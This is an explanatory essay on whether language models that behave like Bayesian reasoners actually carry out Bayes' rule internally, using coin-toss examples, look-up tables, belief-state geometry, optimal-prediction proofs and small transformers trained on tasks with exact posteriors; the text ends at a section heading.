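# Do Language Models That Behave Like Bayesians Carry Out Bayes' Rule Internally?

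## Matching Bayes' rule and carrying it out

Bayesian inference starts with a probability for each of several hypotheses and updates those probabilities as evidence comes in, using a formula called Bayes' rule. Language models are neural networks trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a sequence. Their designers do not write Bayes' rule into them, but on a fair number of tasks their predictions come close to those of an ideal Bayesian reasoner, so researchers often describe the models as Bayesian.

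The description does not specify how the model produces its predictions. A network could hold something like a probability for each hypothesis, adjust it as evidence arrives, and predict from the result. It could also reach the same predictions without computing any such quantities. A behavioural match, meaning agreement between a model's outputs and the ideal reasoner's on a stated set of inputs, cannot show which of these is happening. It also cannot establish what the model will do on other inputs, which is usually what someone relying on the model wants to know.

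### Two coins

For a hypothesis *h* and data *D*, Bayes' rule is

$$P(h \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(D \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

The prior, *P(h)*, is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence. The likelihood, *P(D | h)*, is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The left side is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis after the evidence, and the denominator only makes the posteriors add up to one. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) gives the example of four numbers that fit both "consecutive positive even integers" and a more complicated rule that starts the same way. Since both hypotheses fit the numbers equally well, any difference between their posteriors comes from their priors.

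To predict the next observation, a Bayesian averages over the hypotheses, weighting each by its posterior. The result is the posterior predictive:

$$P(x_{\text{next}} \mid D) = \sum_{h} P(x_{\text{next}} \mid h)\,P(h \mid D)$$

Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random and tosses it three times, getting heads, heads, tails. One coin is fair and lands heads with probability 0.5; the other lands heads with probability 0.8. After the first toss, the posterior probability that it is the 0.8 coin is 0.8 × 0.5 divided by (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5), or 0.615. That figure is the prior for the second toss, and the posterior after the second toss is the prior for the third.

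| Toss | 0.8 coin, before the toss | 0.8 coin, after the toss | Next toss heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| heads | 0.500 | 0.615 | 0.685 |
| heads | 0.615 | 0.719 | 0.716 |
| tails | 0.719 | 0.506 | 0.652 |

This is sequential updating, in which the reasoner stores only the current posterior and revises it after each observation. All-at-once updating calculates the posterior from the whole sequence, without the intermediate figures. The 0.8 coin gives heads, heads, tails with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 and the fair coin does so with probability 0.125, so the posterior for the 0.8 coin is again 0.128 / (0.128 + 0.125) = 0.506. Either way, the predicted probability of heads on the next toss is about 0.65.

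The same calculation can also be done by adding log-odds instead of multiplying probabilities. The log-odds of a hypothesis are the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that it is true and the probability that it is false. Each head adds 0.47 to the log-odds of the 0.8 coin and each tail subtracts 0.92, so the three tosses give a total of 0.024, which converts back to a probability of 0.506. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) treats a running total of this kind as the only quantity an ideal learner must track in the tasks it studies. A researcher who searched a network for the number 0.506 could therefore miss a posterior stored as log-odds.

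### A table with the same answers

Suppose a program counts heads and tails and looks up the pair of counts in a table. The entry for two heads and one tail is 0.65. Ten entries cover every sequence of up to three tosses, and if they are all correct, the program matches the ideal reasoner exactly on those sequences. But it stores no prior or likelihood, and it never computes the probability that the coin is the biased one.

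The table fails on a fourth toss because it has no entry for one. It also fails when the prior changes. If nine coins in ten are fair, a Bayesian who is told this changes the prior probability of a fair coin from 0.5 to 0.9 and predicts heads with probability 0.53 after the same three tosses, while the table still gives 0.65. A trained network is unlikely to be a literal table, but it could learn a smooth function from inputs to answers that fits well across the range of its training and is inaccurate elsewhere.

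Psychologists ran into this problem when studying people. Ernst and Banks asked participants to judge which of two ridges was taller by touch, by sight, or by both. They used the scatter of the single-sense judgements to calculate how a Bayesian would combine the two senses, giving more weight to the more reliable one. The participants' combined judgements closely matched this calculation. In *Bayes in the Brain*, Colombo and Seriès argue that such a result does not show a Bayesian mechanism. The ideal reasoner depends on a prior and on a loss function, which sets how heavily errors of different sizes are penalized, and experimenters have mostly chosen both for mathematical convenience. A good fit therefore shows that the model predicts performance, but it gives little reason to think that anything in the brain corresponds to the prior.

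Maloney and Mamassian (2009), in *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception*, showed how an observer could combine cues almost ideally through a process that bears little resemblance to Bayesian decision theory. Their example, as Colombo and Seriès describe it, is a look-up table that the observer tunes by reinforcement. Maloney and Mamassian consider near-ideal performance a necessary but weak test, and propose a harder one called transfer. Someone who has learned priors and likelihoods separately should be able to recombine them in a new task without much practice. *Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task* applies this test by introducing a new, noisier kind of evidence after training. A Bayesian should rely on it less from the start, whereas someone using something like a table should adjust only after long practice with feedback.

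*Are we really Bayesian?* (Lin, Do and colleagues, 2024) suggests that people fall somewhere in between. Participants guessed where a coin had fallen into a pond, using five dots that stood for splashes and what they had learned about the thrower's accuracy. During training they gave more weight to whichever source was more reliable, as a Bayesian would, though they relied too heavily on the dots. The experimenters then paired a learned prior with a spread of dots that participants had seen only with a different prior. On a scale where 0 is no transfer and 1 is the transfer of an ideal Bayesian, one group averaged 0.59 and another 0.46, a difference that could be due to chance. In a second experiment, participants saw a spread of dots that was new to them, and they did better when it lay inside the range of their training than when it lay outside. So people who looked Bayesian in training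 transferred only part of what an ideal Bayesian would, and there is no reason to expect a trained network to transfer either everything or nothing.

### From beliefs to choices

The comparison gets harder to interpret when the output is a decision. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, a study of models that recommend flights, separate a Bayesian decision into layers. At the bottom are beliefs, the posterior over hypotheses. From these the reasoner works out the expected utility of each option *o*, which is its value under each hypothesis averaged by the posterior:

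$$EU(o) = \sum_{h} P(h \mid D)\,U(o, h)$$

A policy uses these values to give each option a probability of being picked, which is higher for options with higher expected utility. The choice is the option with the highest probability.

At each step, many different inputs can give the same result. Suppose the person watching the coin bets on the next toss, winning one unit if right and losing one if wrong. At a probability of 0.652 for heads, the expected utility of betting on heads is about 0.30 and that of betting on tails about −0.30, so the person bets on heads. They would make the same bet at any posterior that leaves some chance of the 0.8 coin, so we cannot tell from a record of the bets whether they are applying Bayes' rule or simply always betting on heads.

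Access to the stated probabilities helps but doesn't remove the difficulty, because reasoners with very different beliefs can state the same probability. For example, there could be a third coin that lands heads with probability 0.65. A reasoner who is certain of having this coin predicts heads with probability 0.65, and so does one who is evenly split between the other two coins. Their predictions differ only after another toss. If it lands heads, the split reasoner moves to 0.685, while the certain one stays at 0.65.

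Conversely, a system can hold a correct belief and fail to use it. In *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, Wu (2026) constructs two systems that face a task with a hidden switch. The right answer is to repeat the input bit if the switch is off and to flip it if the switch is on. One example reveals the setting, and both systems correctly update the same stored probability and, when asked, report it accurately. Only one of them uses it to answer. The other always repeats the input, so it fails whenever the switch is on, even though both systems always report the same posterior.

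### When the hidden state moves

In the coin example, the latent variable (the unobserved quantity that generates the data) is which coin is in use, and it stays fixed. Much of the work on what networks represent uses hidden Markov models, whose latent variable changes over time. A hidden Markov model moves between hidden states and emits visible symbols, with probabilities that depend on its current state. An observer who knows these probabilities still has to infer the current state from the symbols. The observer's probability distribution over the hidden states is called a belief state.

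Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, write the update after a symbol *x* as

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)}\, \mathbf{1}}$$

Here *η* is the old belief state, written as a row of probabilities, and *η′* is the new one. The matrix *T*⁽ˣ⁾ holds, for each pair of states, the probability that a process in the first state emits *x* and moves to the second. The bold 1 is a column of ones, so the denominator is the sum of the entries in the numerator. The formula combines Bayes' rule with the process's move to a new state. For each possible new state, it adds up the probabilities of emitting *x* and moving there from each old state, with each old state weighted by its old probability. It then rescales the totals so that they sum to one.

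One of their example processes emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. An observer who arrives in the middle gives each of the three phases a probability of one third. If the observer sees a 1, it came from either the phase that always emits 1 or the random phase. The first is twice as likely, so the next bit will be random with probability two thirds. If the next symbol is 0, the observer is then evenly split between expecting the fixed 0 and expecting the fixed 1. If the observer had instead seen 0 and then 1, they would know that a random bit was next.

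Both observers give the next symbol even odds, as would an observer who had seen nothing. But their belief states differ, and so do their forecasts for symbols further ahead. A model could therefore score perfectly on next-symbol prediction at that moment even if it had lost the distinction between these belief states.

The example also shows that counting is not always enough. Coin tosses are exchangeable, meaning their joint probability does not depend on their order, so the counts of heads and tails contain everything relevant. In the moving process, "10" and "01" have the same counts but lead to different beliefs. All-at-once updating is still possible, because Shai and colleagues also give a single formula for the belief state that multiplies the matrices for the whole sequence in order and rescales once at the end. However, a look-up table may need an entry for every distinct sequence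 rather than every pair of counts, and the number of sequences doubles with each new binary symbol.

### What a transformer does with a sequence

The language models discussed here are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector at each position passes through a stack of layers, each of which takes it as input and adds something to it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Part of each layer, called attention, moves information between positions. Attention consists of heads, which *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) describes as components that route information across the network. For the current position, a head computes weights over that position and the earlier ones,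 then uses them to bring in a weighted mixture of information from those positions. The rest of the layer processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token that could come next.

Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that govern all these operations, so that these probabilities fit real text. The weights don't change while the model reads a prompt, but the model can still pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, an ability called in-context learning. *The Bayesian Reflex* (2026) draws an analogy between a transformer's prediction, which is a single function of the question and the examples, and the posterior predictive, which is an average over hypotheses weighted by the posterior. The transformer's function has no term marked "posterior", so if the network does hold a posterior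 for a given prompt, it has to be somewhere in the activations, the vectors that the network computes on the way to its answer.

The transformer architecture makes it easier to update on all the evidence at once than one observation at a time. A layer can use only what the layers below it have computed, at the same position or earlier ones. If each update depends on the previous posterior, each observation takes at least one more layer, and a long prompt soon needs more layers than the model has (unless the model writes intermediate results into its own text and reads them back). Attention can gather the evidence from all earlier positions in one step, so all-at-once updating is the more natural guess for long sequences, though only examining the inside of a trained network can confirm it.

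### Three readings of "the model is Bayesian"

The weakest reading concerns only the input-output function. A model is Bayesian in this sense if its predictions match those Bayes' rule would give for some prior and over some range of inputs, as the ten-entry table's predictions do.

A stronger reading is that the model holds states that act as beliefs, meaning that something inside it varies with the evidence as a posterior should, and the output depends on it accordingly. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), a study of networks trained across many related tasks, distinguishes the finding that such agents act like Bayes-optimal ones from the structural claim that their memory tracks the sufficient statistics of the uncertainty, the summary of past data that inference needs. The table program is a difficult case for this reading. It keeps two counters, and because each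 head is worth 0.47 and each tail −0.92, an outsider with that formula could compute the posterior from the counters exactly. Altering a counter would also alter the prediction in the way a changed belief would. One might reasonably say that the program has a belief about the coin in an awkward format, or object that the counters support only one use, while a belief ought to be available for others, such as a bet on which coin it is. Wu's second system shows why the objection has some force.

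On the most demanding reading, which is what implementation means here, the model performs the steps of Bayes' rule: it combines a prior with likelihoods, normalises in some way, and uses the result to produce its output. Evidence for implementation has to connect operations in the network with operations in the rule, for instance through a causal abstraction, a mapping under which interventions on both have matching effects. Tests for implementation also have to allow for more than one procedure. Tsvilodub and colleagues note that sequential and all-at-once updating are equivalent ways of computing the posterior, and that only sequential updating needs intermediate posteriors. A network without them may still be calculating a posterior from all the evidence together.

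Philosophers disagree about how much of this the word "Bayesian" requires. Williams and Drayson review the dispute as it concerns brains in *Realism and instrumentalism in Bayesian cognitive science*. Ned Block holds that a Bayesian model of vision doesn't commit us to saying that the visual system represents priors or likelihoods, or that it multiplies them, and he concludes that such models are useful instruments. Michael Rescorla accepts that a system may lack an explicit list of probabilities, but he thinks a Bayesian model still describes something real if the system approximately conforms to Bayesian norms. Nico Orlandi has suggested that priors might be biases in how a system processes its inputs, and not representations. Williams and Drayson favor the more permissive use of the word. Two researchers can therefore agree on every measurement of a language model and still disagree over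 whether to call it Bayesian.

Much of the confusion comes from using Bayes' rule to answer two kinds of question. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which a system can be described. The computational level covers the problem the system solves and the ideal solution, the algorithmic level covers the representations and procedures it uses, and the implementation level covers only their physical realisation. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) borrows his example of a cash register. Shoppers expect the total to be the same whatever order the items are rung up in. From this we can infer that the machine adds, but not how it does so.

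Griffiths and colleagues point out that Bayes' rule can specify the best possible answer to an inference problem, at the computational level, or serve as a hypothesis about the procedure a system follows, at the algorithmic level. They caution against inferring the second from the first, since a neural network may approximate the ideal answer very well by quite different means. Colombo and Seriès, by contrast, place Bayesian models at the algorithmic level from the outset, as one of several classes of methods for producing an estimate.

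A computational-level account can be useful without any claim about mechanism, and Ku and colleagues think it is useful even for systems that only roughly approximate Bayesian inference. They cite a test in which GPT-4, an older model, counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because 30 appears more often in ordinary text. A Bayesian analysis of next-token prediction gives reason to expect such errors, in which the probability of the answer affects performance on a task where it should not matter. The analysis does not show where in the network that influence arises, or whether any part of the network multiplies a prior by a likelihood.

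## What training for prediction guarantees, and what it leaves open

A short proof gives a reason to expect networks trained for prediction to behave like Bayesians. When the source of the data varies between training sequences and the network isn't told which source it is seeing, the predictions with the lowest average error are exactly those of an ideal Bayesian. The proof applies to any kind of network, however it computes its predictions, so it supports few conclusions about implementation.

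### Why the best predictor is Bayesian

A program could generate training data using the same two coins, the fair one and the 0.8 one. For each sequence, it would pick one coin at random, toss it repeatedly and record only the results. In a million sequences, about 126,500 would begin with heads, heads, tails, with 64,000 from the 0.8 coin and 62,500 from the fair one. The next toss would be heads in about 51,200 of the sequences from the 0.8 coin and 31,250 of those from the fair coin. Together these are 65.2% of the 126,500, which matches the posterior predictive that Bayes' rule gave for these tosses. The data would have the right frequencies because the program picks a coin first and then tosses it, without ever applying Bayes' rule. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes such samples as implicitly filtered by Bayes' rule.

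Training penalises the network by its log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If the network predicts heads with probability *q* after heads, heads, tails, its average loss at that point, in bits, is

$$-0.652 \log_2 q \;-\; 0.348 \log_2 (1-q)$$

The expected loss is lowest at *q* = 0.652, the average over the two coins, where it equals 0.932 bits. A network that answered 0.5, as if the coin were certainly fair, would lose 1 bit on average, and one that answered 0.8, as if it were certainly the other coin, would lose 1.018 bits.

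The general proof treats whole sequences. If *h* is the latent variable, the process that generates the data gives a sequence of *n* tokens the probability

$$P(x_{1:n}) = \sum_h P(h)\,P(x_{1:n} \mid h)$$

Let *Q* be the probability that some predictor gives to the same sequence. That probability is the product of its next-token probabilities, so its log losses at the separate positions add up to −log *Q*. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, compare its expected loss with that of *P* itself:

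$$\mathbb{E}[-\log Q(x_{1:n})] - \mathbb{E}[-\log P(x_{1:n})] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) \ge 0$$

The right-hand side is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero only when the two are equal, so the predictor with the lowest expected loss is *P*. Its next-token predictions follow by dividing the probability of the longer sequence by that of the shorter one:

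$$P(x_n \mid x_{<n}) = \frac{P(x_{1:n})}{P(x_{<n})} = \sum_h P(x_n \mid h, x_{<n})\;\frac{P(h)\,P(x_{<n} \mid h)}{P(x_{<n})}$$

By Bayes' rule, the last fraction is the posterior of *h* given the tokens so far, so the whole expression is the posterior predictive. The loss does not contain *h*, and the network receives only tokens. The average over hypotheses comes from how the data were generated.

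### Conditions on the proof

Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, call this an idealised limit that needs enough capacity, infinite data and perfect optimisation. The network must be able to compute the ideal predictions, and it must train on enough sequences for its average loss on them to approximate the expected loss. The training procedure, which changes the weights in small steps, must also reach the minimum. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly. Genewein and colleagues add a concern about inputs from outside the training distribution. More data and better optimisation of the same objective do not help with this problem.

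However, the KL divergence weights each error by how often the sequence occurs in training, so an error on a sequence that never occurs adds nothing to the loss. Suppose every training sequence is four tosses long. The ten-entry table of counts described earlier then achieves the lowest possible loss, since it gives the right probability for each of the four tosses. It satisfies the theorem but has no entry for a fifth toss. Ortega and colleagues likewise note that a trained network's accuracy on inputs that never occurred in training, especially longer sequences, depends on how the network happens to generalise.

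The guarantee also holds only on average over the prior, which is the mix of sources in the training data. On a sequence from the fair coin alone, a program that always answers 0.5 beats the Bayesian, who has to allow for the other coin. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) evaluate trained transformers by their excess loss, which they note cannot be negative when the test sources come from the training prior but can be when the experimenter fixes the source. The theorem does not cover what happens when someone changes the mix of coins after training, or tells the network that nine coins in ten are fair, unless the training data included such cases.

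Genewein and colleagues still think the Bayesian ideal is informative about large language models, because models get closer to it as they get better at prediction. This argument is fair for outputs on text like the training text, but weaker for unusual prompts, which contribute little to the average loss.

### No algorithm in the theorem

The proof compares functions from inputs to probabilities, and any procedure that computes the right function counts as optimal. Ortega and colleagues work through a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1, all values being equally likely beforehand. A textbook Bayesian would update a curve over all possible biases and average over it. The answer reduces to a formula,

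$$P(\text{heads next}) = \frac{n_H + 1}{t + 2}$$

where *n_H* is the number of heads in *t* tosses. After two heads and a tail it gives 0.6. A program that computes this fraction needs two counters and a division, and never handles a distribution over biases. Feder and Urbanke propose a similar division of labour in transformers, in which attention accumulates statistics such as counts and the rest of the layer learns a map from the statistics to a forecast.

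The theorem doesn't determine what the hypotheses are about, either. Suppose an urn holds one red ball and one blue one, and someone repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back with another of the same colour. The probability that the next ball is red follows the same formula, with reds in place of heads, so the urn and the coin of unknown bias produce statistically identical data. A network trained on draws from the urn would match an ideal reasoner estimating a coin's bias, although no coin exists. Shai and colleagues observe that infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same process, and that such a model can generate any set of token sequences if it may have infinitely many states. So for ordinary text, the theorist partly chooses the latent variable. Calling a language model's prediction a posterior predictive adds little until someone specifies the hypotheses.

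In *Bayes-filtered transformers*, a talk abstract, Wei calls a transformer trained on such data "Bayesian by construction, even though it never explicitly represents a posterior". "By construction" refers here to the data and the loss, so this is the weakest of the three readings of "Bayesian", the one about inputs and outputs. The claim that the transformer never explicitly represents a posterior is true of its output, which is only a distribution over next tokens. Its activations might still hold a posterior in some form, which the theorem neither requires nor rules out.

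### From meta-learning to in-context learning

Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind wrote about meta-learning, which trains a network on many related tasks so that it adapts quickly to a new one. Building a probabilistic model by hand and working out its updates is often intractable. They pointed out that one could instead sample tasks, train a network with memory to predict, and get a system that behaves "as if" it had the probabilistic model. In their account, the Bayesian updates happen implicitly, without anyone computing them. They went beyond the theorem about outputs and claimed that the network's memory comes to hold sufficient statistics, the summary of the past that prediction needs. But they acknowledged that training does not force this summary to be as small as possible, and that networks with different random starting weights can end up with different internal states.

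In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to language models. Their latent variable is a concept that runs through a whole document. Short biographies, for example, tend to move from name to nationality to occupation. A model trained on such documents has to infer the concept from the opening sentences to predict the rest. Given a prompt that lists Albert Einstein as German and Mahatma Gandhi as Indian and then names Marie Curie, it can infer the same concept and complete the line with "Polish".

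Such a prompt is unusual compared with the training data, because real biographies rarely jump from one person's nationality to another person's name. Xie and colleagues modelled each concept as a hidden Markov model and examined the ratio of the prompt's probability under a wrong concept to its probability under the right one. The content of each example provides evidence against the wrong concept, while the unnatural join between examples introduces an error of limited size. If the evidence in each example outweighs that error, the ratio shrinks towards zero as examples accumulate, and the most probable completion becomes the correct one.

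"An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference" (Xie et al.) assumes that the language model fits its training distribution exactly and derives what it would then predict. The result is therefore about that distribution, and the inference in the title is a property of the probabilities. In the paper's experiments on small synthetic data, larger models learned better from examples in the prompt than smaller ones did, even when both had reached the same training loss, so training loss alone does not determine how a model handles prompts.

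### Whether good prediction requires beliefs

Someone who thinks models have internal beliefs can reply that a model can't predict a long sequence well without keeping track of something like a posterior. As the example of the third coin showed, reasoners with different beliefs can agree about the next toss and disagree about later ones. Someone certain that a coin is fair and someone evenly split between biases of 0.2 and 0.8 both give heads a probability of 0.5. But the first person gives two heads in a row a probability of 0.25, and the second gives it 0.34 (half of 0.2 × 0.2 plus half of 0.8 × 0.8). After one head, the second person's probability of another head rises to 0.68, so a model has to preserve the difference between these beliefs to predict the whole sequence correctly.

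Training on next tokens indirectly rewards a network for keeping information that only helps with later predictions. Suppose each training sequence opens with F for a fair coin or M for a coin equally likely to have a 0.2 or 0.8 probability of heads, and that the two letters are equally common. The first toss is heads half the time after either letter, so a network that discards the letter can still predict that toss as well as possible. But if the first toss is heads, the probability of a second heads is 0.5 after F and 0.68 after M. Without the letter, the network's best prediction is 0.59, which raises its average loss on the second toss by 0.024 bits. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* splits excess loss into the part due to information missing from the network's summary of the context and the part due to error in how the network uses what remains. The 0.024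 bits belong to the first part, so improving the final prediction step can't recover them. The loss is also small enough that a network in real training might never learn to avoid it.

How much this argument shows depends on the architecture. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and carries forward a state vector of fixed length, which is its only record of earlier tokens. If the states after F and M are the same, they will still be the same after the next toss, and the network can't predict 0.5 in one case and 0.68 in the other. Shai and colleagues cite a theorem that a recurrent network which predicts each next token as well as possible must hold in its state all the information from the past that is relevant to the future. They call the implication for transformers "much less obvious".

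A transformer can predict perfectly even if the vector it uses for one prediction lacks information it needs for later ones. *The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) proves this with two equally likely sequences, ACA and BCB. The second letter is always C, so a perfect predictor can use the same vector to predict it after A and after B. That shared vector doesn't contain the information about how the sequence will end. After AC and BC, the predictor uses different vectors, which it computes afresh from the full sequence so far. The proof concerns only the vector that enters the output step. The first letter has to remain readable somewhere in the network, and in a transformer it stays available at its earlier position, where attention can retrieve it.

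Hu and colleagues also prove that training the model to predict several future tokens separately does not close this gap. In the coin example, each of the two tosses is heads with probability 0.5 after either F or M, and only the probability of the pair differs. Hu and colleagues propose a different objective, in which the network also reads the end of the sequence and predicts the token just before it. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, train a transformer so that its final vector at one position, together with the next token, is enough to predict its final vector at the next position. Both groups prove that a network that meets its objective perfectly must hold a sufficient summary of the past at every position. Teoh and colleagues explain that ordinary training does not guarantee this because a transformer's memory grows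 with the text, so nothing in its design requires it to compress the past into a compact state.

Even for a recurrent network, the argument shows what information must be present, but little about its form. Hu and colleagues use "belief state" for any vector from which one could sample the whole future correctly. By that definition, a complete list of past tosses is a belief state, and so is the table program's pair of counters, although the program never computes a posterior from them. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-set weights that perfectly predicts a process in which every third bit depends on the two random bits before it. No linear map recovers the correct belief states from that transformer's activations. Shai and colleagues found by experiment that the transformers they trained did hold belief states in a linearly readable form, but good prediction does not guarantee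 this.

### What the 2026 proofs cover

Since training for prediction fixes only the outputs, some theorists have studied what the transformer's operations can do. Their results support claims of different strength. An architecture can *express* Bayesian inference if some network of that design, perhaps a very large one, would carry it out. A more specific result gives the weights of such a network, with a check that they work. That *trained* weights carry out Bayesian inference is a further claim, and it is what people usually mean when they call a language model Bayesian.

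*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) proves that if one layer's residual stream already encodes the posterior in a suitable form, two more transformer blocks are enough to approximate the posterior predictive to within a chosen tolerance. The theorem concerns what a transformer can express, and the paper explicitly leaves aside whether training finds this arrangement and whether trained models meet the conditions. *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context* (2026) gives a more specific proof that specifies the matrices of every layer, with most entries set to zero and a step size for each layer chosen to keep the repeated corrections stable.

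Coppola (2026) makes the boldest claim in *Transformers are Bayesian Networks*, that every transformer of a certain type performs Bayesian inference whatever its weights are. It does this through belief propagation, an algorithm that works on a graph of connected yes-or-no statements and repeatedly updates each statement's probability from those of its neighbours. For example, if two independent pieces of evidence would separately move a statement from even odds to probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, together they give 0.73, because their log-odds add. In Coppola's account, attention gathers the neighbours' probabilities and the rest of the layer combines them, so each layer performs one round of the algorithm.

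A computer has checked Coppola's proofs in the language Lean, so their correctness is not in doubt. The theorem defines its graph from the network's weights and attention patterns, with one statement for each token position, and Coppola describes the proof as "definitional". The theorem therefore holds for random weights as well as trained ones. It applies equally to a network that tracks which coin is in use and one that does not use the tosses, since nothing links the statements in the graph to the coin. Coppola anticipates the objection that the result is trivial, and replies that it is informative that the two computations coincide because nobody designed the transformer as belief propagation. That may be right as an observation about the architecture, but it gives no reason to think that a particular model represents a posterior about anything a user would recognise.

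The theorem also depends on using the sigmoid, a function that converts log-odds into probabilities, when a layer combines its evidence. The formula first converts the incoming probabilities to log-odds, but a standard layer has no separate step for that. Current language models also mostly use other functions in place of the sigmoid. Coppola calls those functions compatible with belief propagation but concedes that the guarantee about internal quantities doesn't hold for them. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover Coppola's own training experiment, in which a small standard network learned to output posteriors to within about 0.001 on average. That network was trained directly on the correct posteriors, so the experiment doesn't test whether training on next-token prediction would produce the same result.

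Yang (2026), in *Transformer Architectures as Complete Bayes Processes*, proves that a transformer's update is exact posterior inference if it satisfies one condition. In the coin example, a coin is picked at random and tossed, and the update is used to guess which coin it was. The condition requires that, over many repetitions, each pairing of toss results and guessed coin occur as often as the same pairing of toss results and true coin. Of all the sequences that begin heads, heads, tails, 50.6% come from the 0.8 coin, so after those tosses the guess must be the 0.8 coin 50.6% of the time, which is that coin's posterior probability. The condition therefore comes very close to assuming the conclusion, and the proof mainly shows that only one update can satisfy it.

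Yang's proof treats attention and the other layers as part of the likelihood, which maps the latent variable to the observed output. The update is a separate component, and the proof does not specify a mechanism for it. A language model runs in the opposite direction, from observed tokens to a prediction. Yang notes that the result assumes nothing about training or data, and that whether any actual model meets the condition remains an empirical question.

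Training can fail to find weights that solve a simple problem, even when such weights exist. Hu and colleagues tested transformers on graphs in which several paths lead out from a central point. The prompt lists the connections and names a goal, and the model has to write out the path to it. Earlier results imply that a transformer can represent the solution. With ordinary next-token training, however, models quickly learned to follow whatever path they were on and chose the first step at random, so with five paths they succeeded at most a fifth of the time. Hu and colleagues prove that once a model has learned this shortcut, the remaining problem is at least as hard as computing whether the sum of a string of bits is odd or even, which is known to be difficult for gradient-based training. A similar architecture trained with their modified objective solved the task.

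Coppola's constructed weights could still be useful to people who study trained networks, because they provide specific patterns to test for. If a trained network reasons over a structured set of facts the way Coppola's construction does, some of its attention heads should each match positions on a single dimension and copy a single value from one place to another, and the following step should add log-odds.

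## Small models trained where the exact posterior is known

Nobody can calculate the exact posterior for ordinary text, because nobody knows the process that generated it. Researchers therefore have to generate the data themselves to compare a trained network directly with Bayes' rule. Naman Agarwal, Siddhartha Dalal and Vishal Misra (2025) built tasks for this, which they called Bayesian wind tunnels. In each task, a formula or a short algorithm gives the exact posterior, and there are far too many hypotheses for a network to memorise the answers.

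Agarwal, Dalal and Misra trained small transformers, with two to three million parameters, on these tasks. Since log loss is lowest for the posterior predictive, a well-trained network should come close to the exact answer. They measured how close the networks came, then looked inside them to see how they computed their answers. They wanted to know whether transformers "genuinely implement Bayesian inference rather than merely mimicking it", and concluded that transformers do implement it.

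### Two tasks with exact answers

The bijection task resembles a substitution cipher. For every sequence, a program picks a new random bijection, which pairs each of 20 input symbols with a different output symbol. The program reveals one pair at a time, and the network has to predict the output for each new input. No output can occur twice, so each revealed pair rules out one output for the remaining inputs.

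At position *k*, the sequence has already used *k* − 1 outputs, and the others are equally likely. Entropy measures how uncertain a distribution is, and for *m* equally likely outcomes it is log₂ *m* bits. The exact answer at position *k* therefore has entropy

$$H_k = \log_2(20 - k + 1)$$

| Position *k* | Outputs still possible | Entropy (bits) | Drop since the previous position |
|---|---|---|---|
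| 1 | 20 | 4.322 | |
| 2 | 19 | 4.248 | 0.074 |
| 3 | 18 | 4.170 | 0.078 |
| 10 | 11 | 3.459 | 0.126 |
| 18 | 3 | 1.585 | 0.415 |
| 19 | 2 | 1.000 | 0.585 |
| 20 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 |

The early drops are far below one bit. A network that ignored the first pair would be off by only 0.074 bits at the second position, so the comparison has to be precise to show whether the network uses the early evidence.

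The other task uses hidden Markov models with five hidden states. The program draws new transition and emission probabilities for every sequence and gives them to the network in a header. The network must work out the belief state after each symbol, and the exact answer comes from the update formula given earlier. Most symbols only make some states more likely than others, whereas a pair in the bijection task either rules out an output or leaves it possible. The hidden state also keeps changing during the sequence.

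### How closely the outputs match

On bijections, the entropy of the transformer's predictions differed from the exact value by 0.003 bits on average, about 4% of the first drop in the table. On hidden Markov models, the average error was 0.000075 bits for sequences of 20 symbols, the length used in training. It rose to 0.029 bits for sequences of 50 symbols, which is still about 1% of the 2.32 bits of entropy in a uniform distribution over five states. Networks trained from five random starting points gave almost the same results.

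Two different distributions can have the same entropy. At the second position of the bijection task, for example, a network that spread its probability evenly over the wrong set of 19 outputs would have an entropy error of zero. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra therefore also compared the distributions directly, using the KL divergence and the total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. These comparisons supported the match between the network's distributions and the exact ones.

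They also shuffled the labels of the hidden states. Calling state 1 "state 4" doesn't change the process, so an ideal reasoner would do equally well either way. The transformer's error was almost the same before and after the shuffle, which is evidence against the network having learned habits tied to particular labels. But this is a weak test. If the program draws processes without regard to labels, a relabelled process is as likely as the original to appear in training, so any network that fits the training data well should pass.

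### Transformers, Mamba, LSTMs and MLPs

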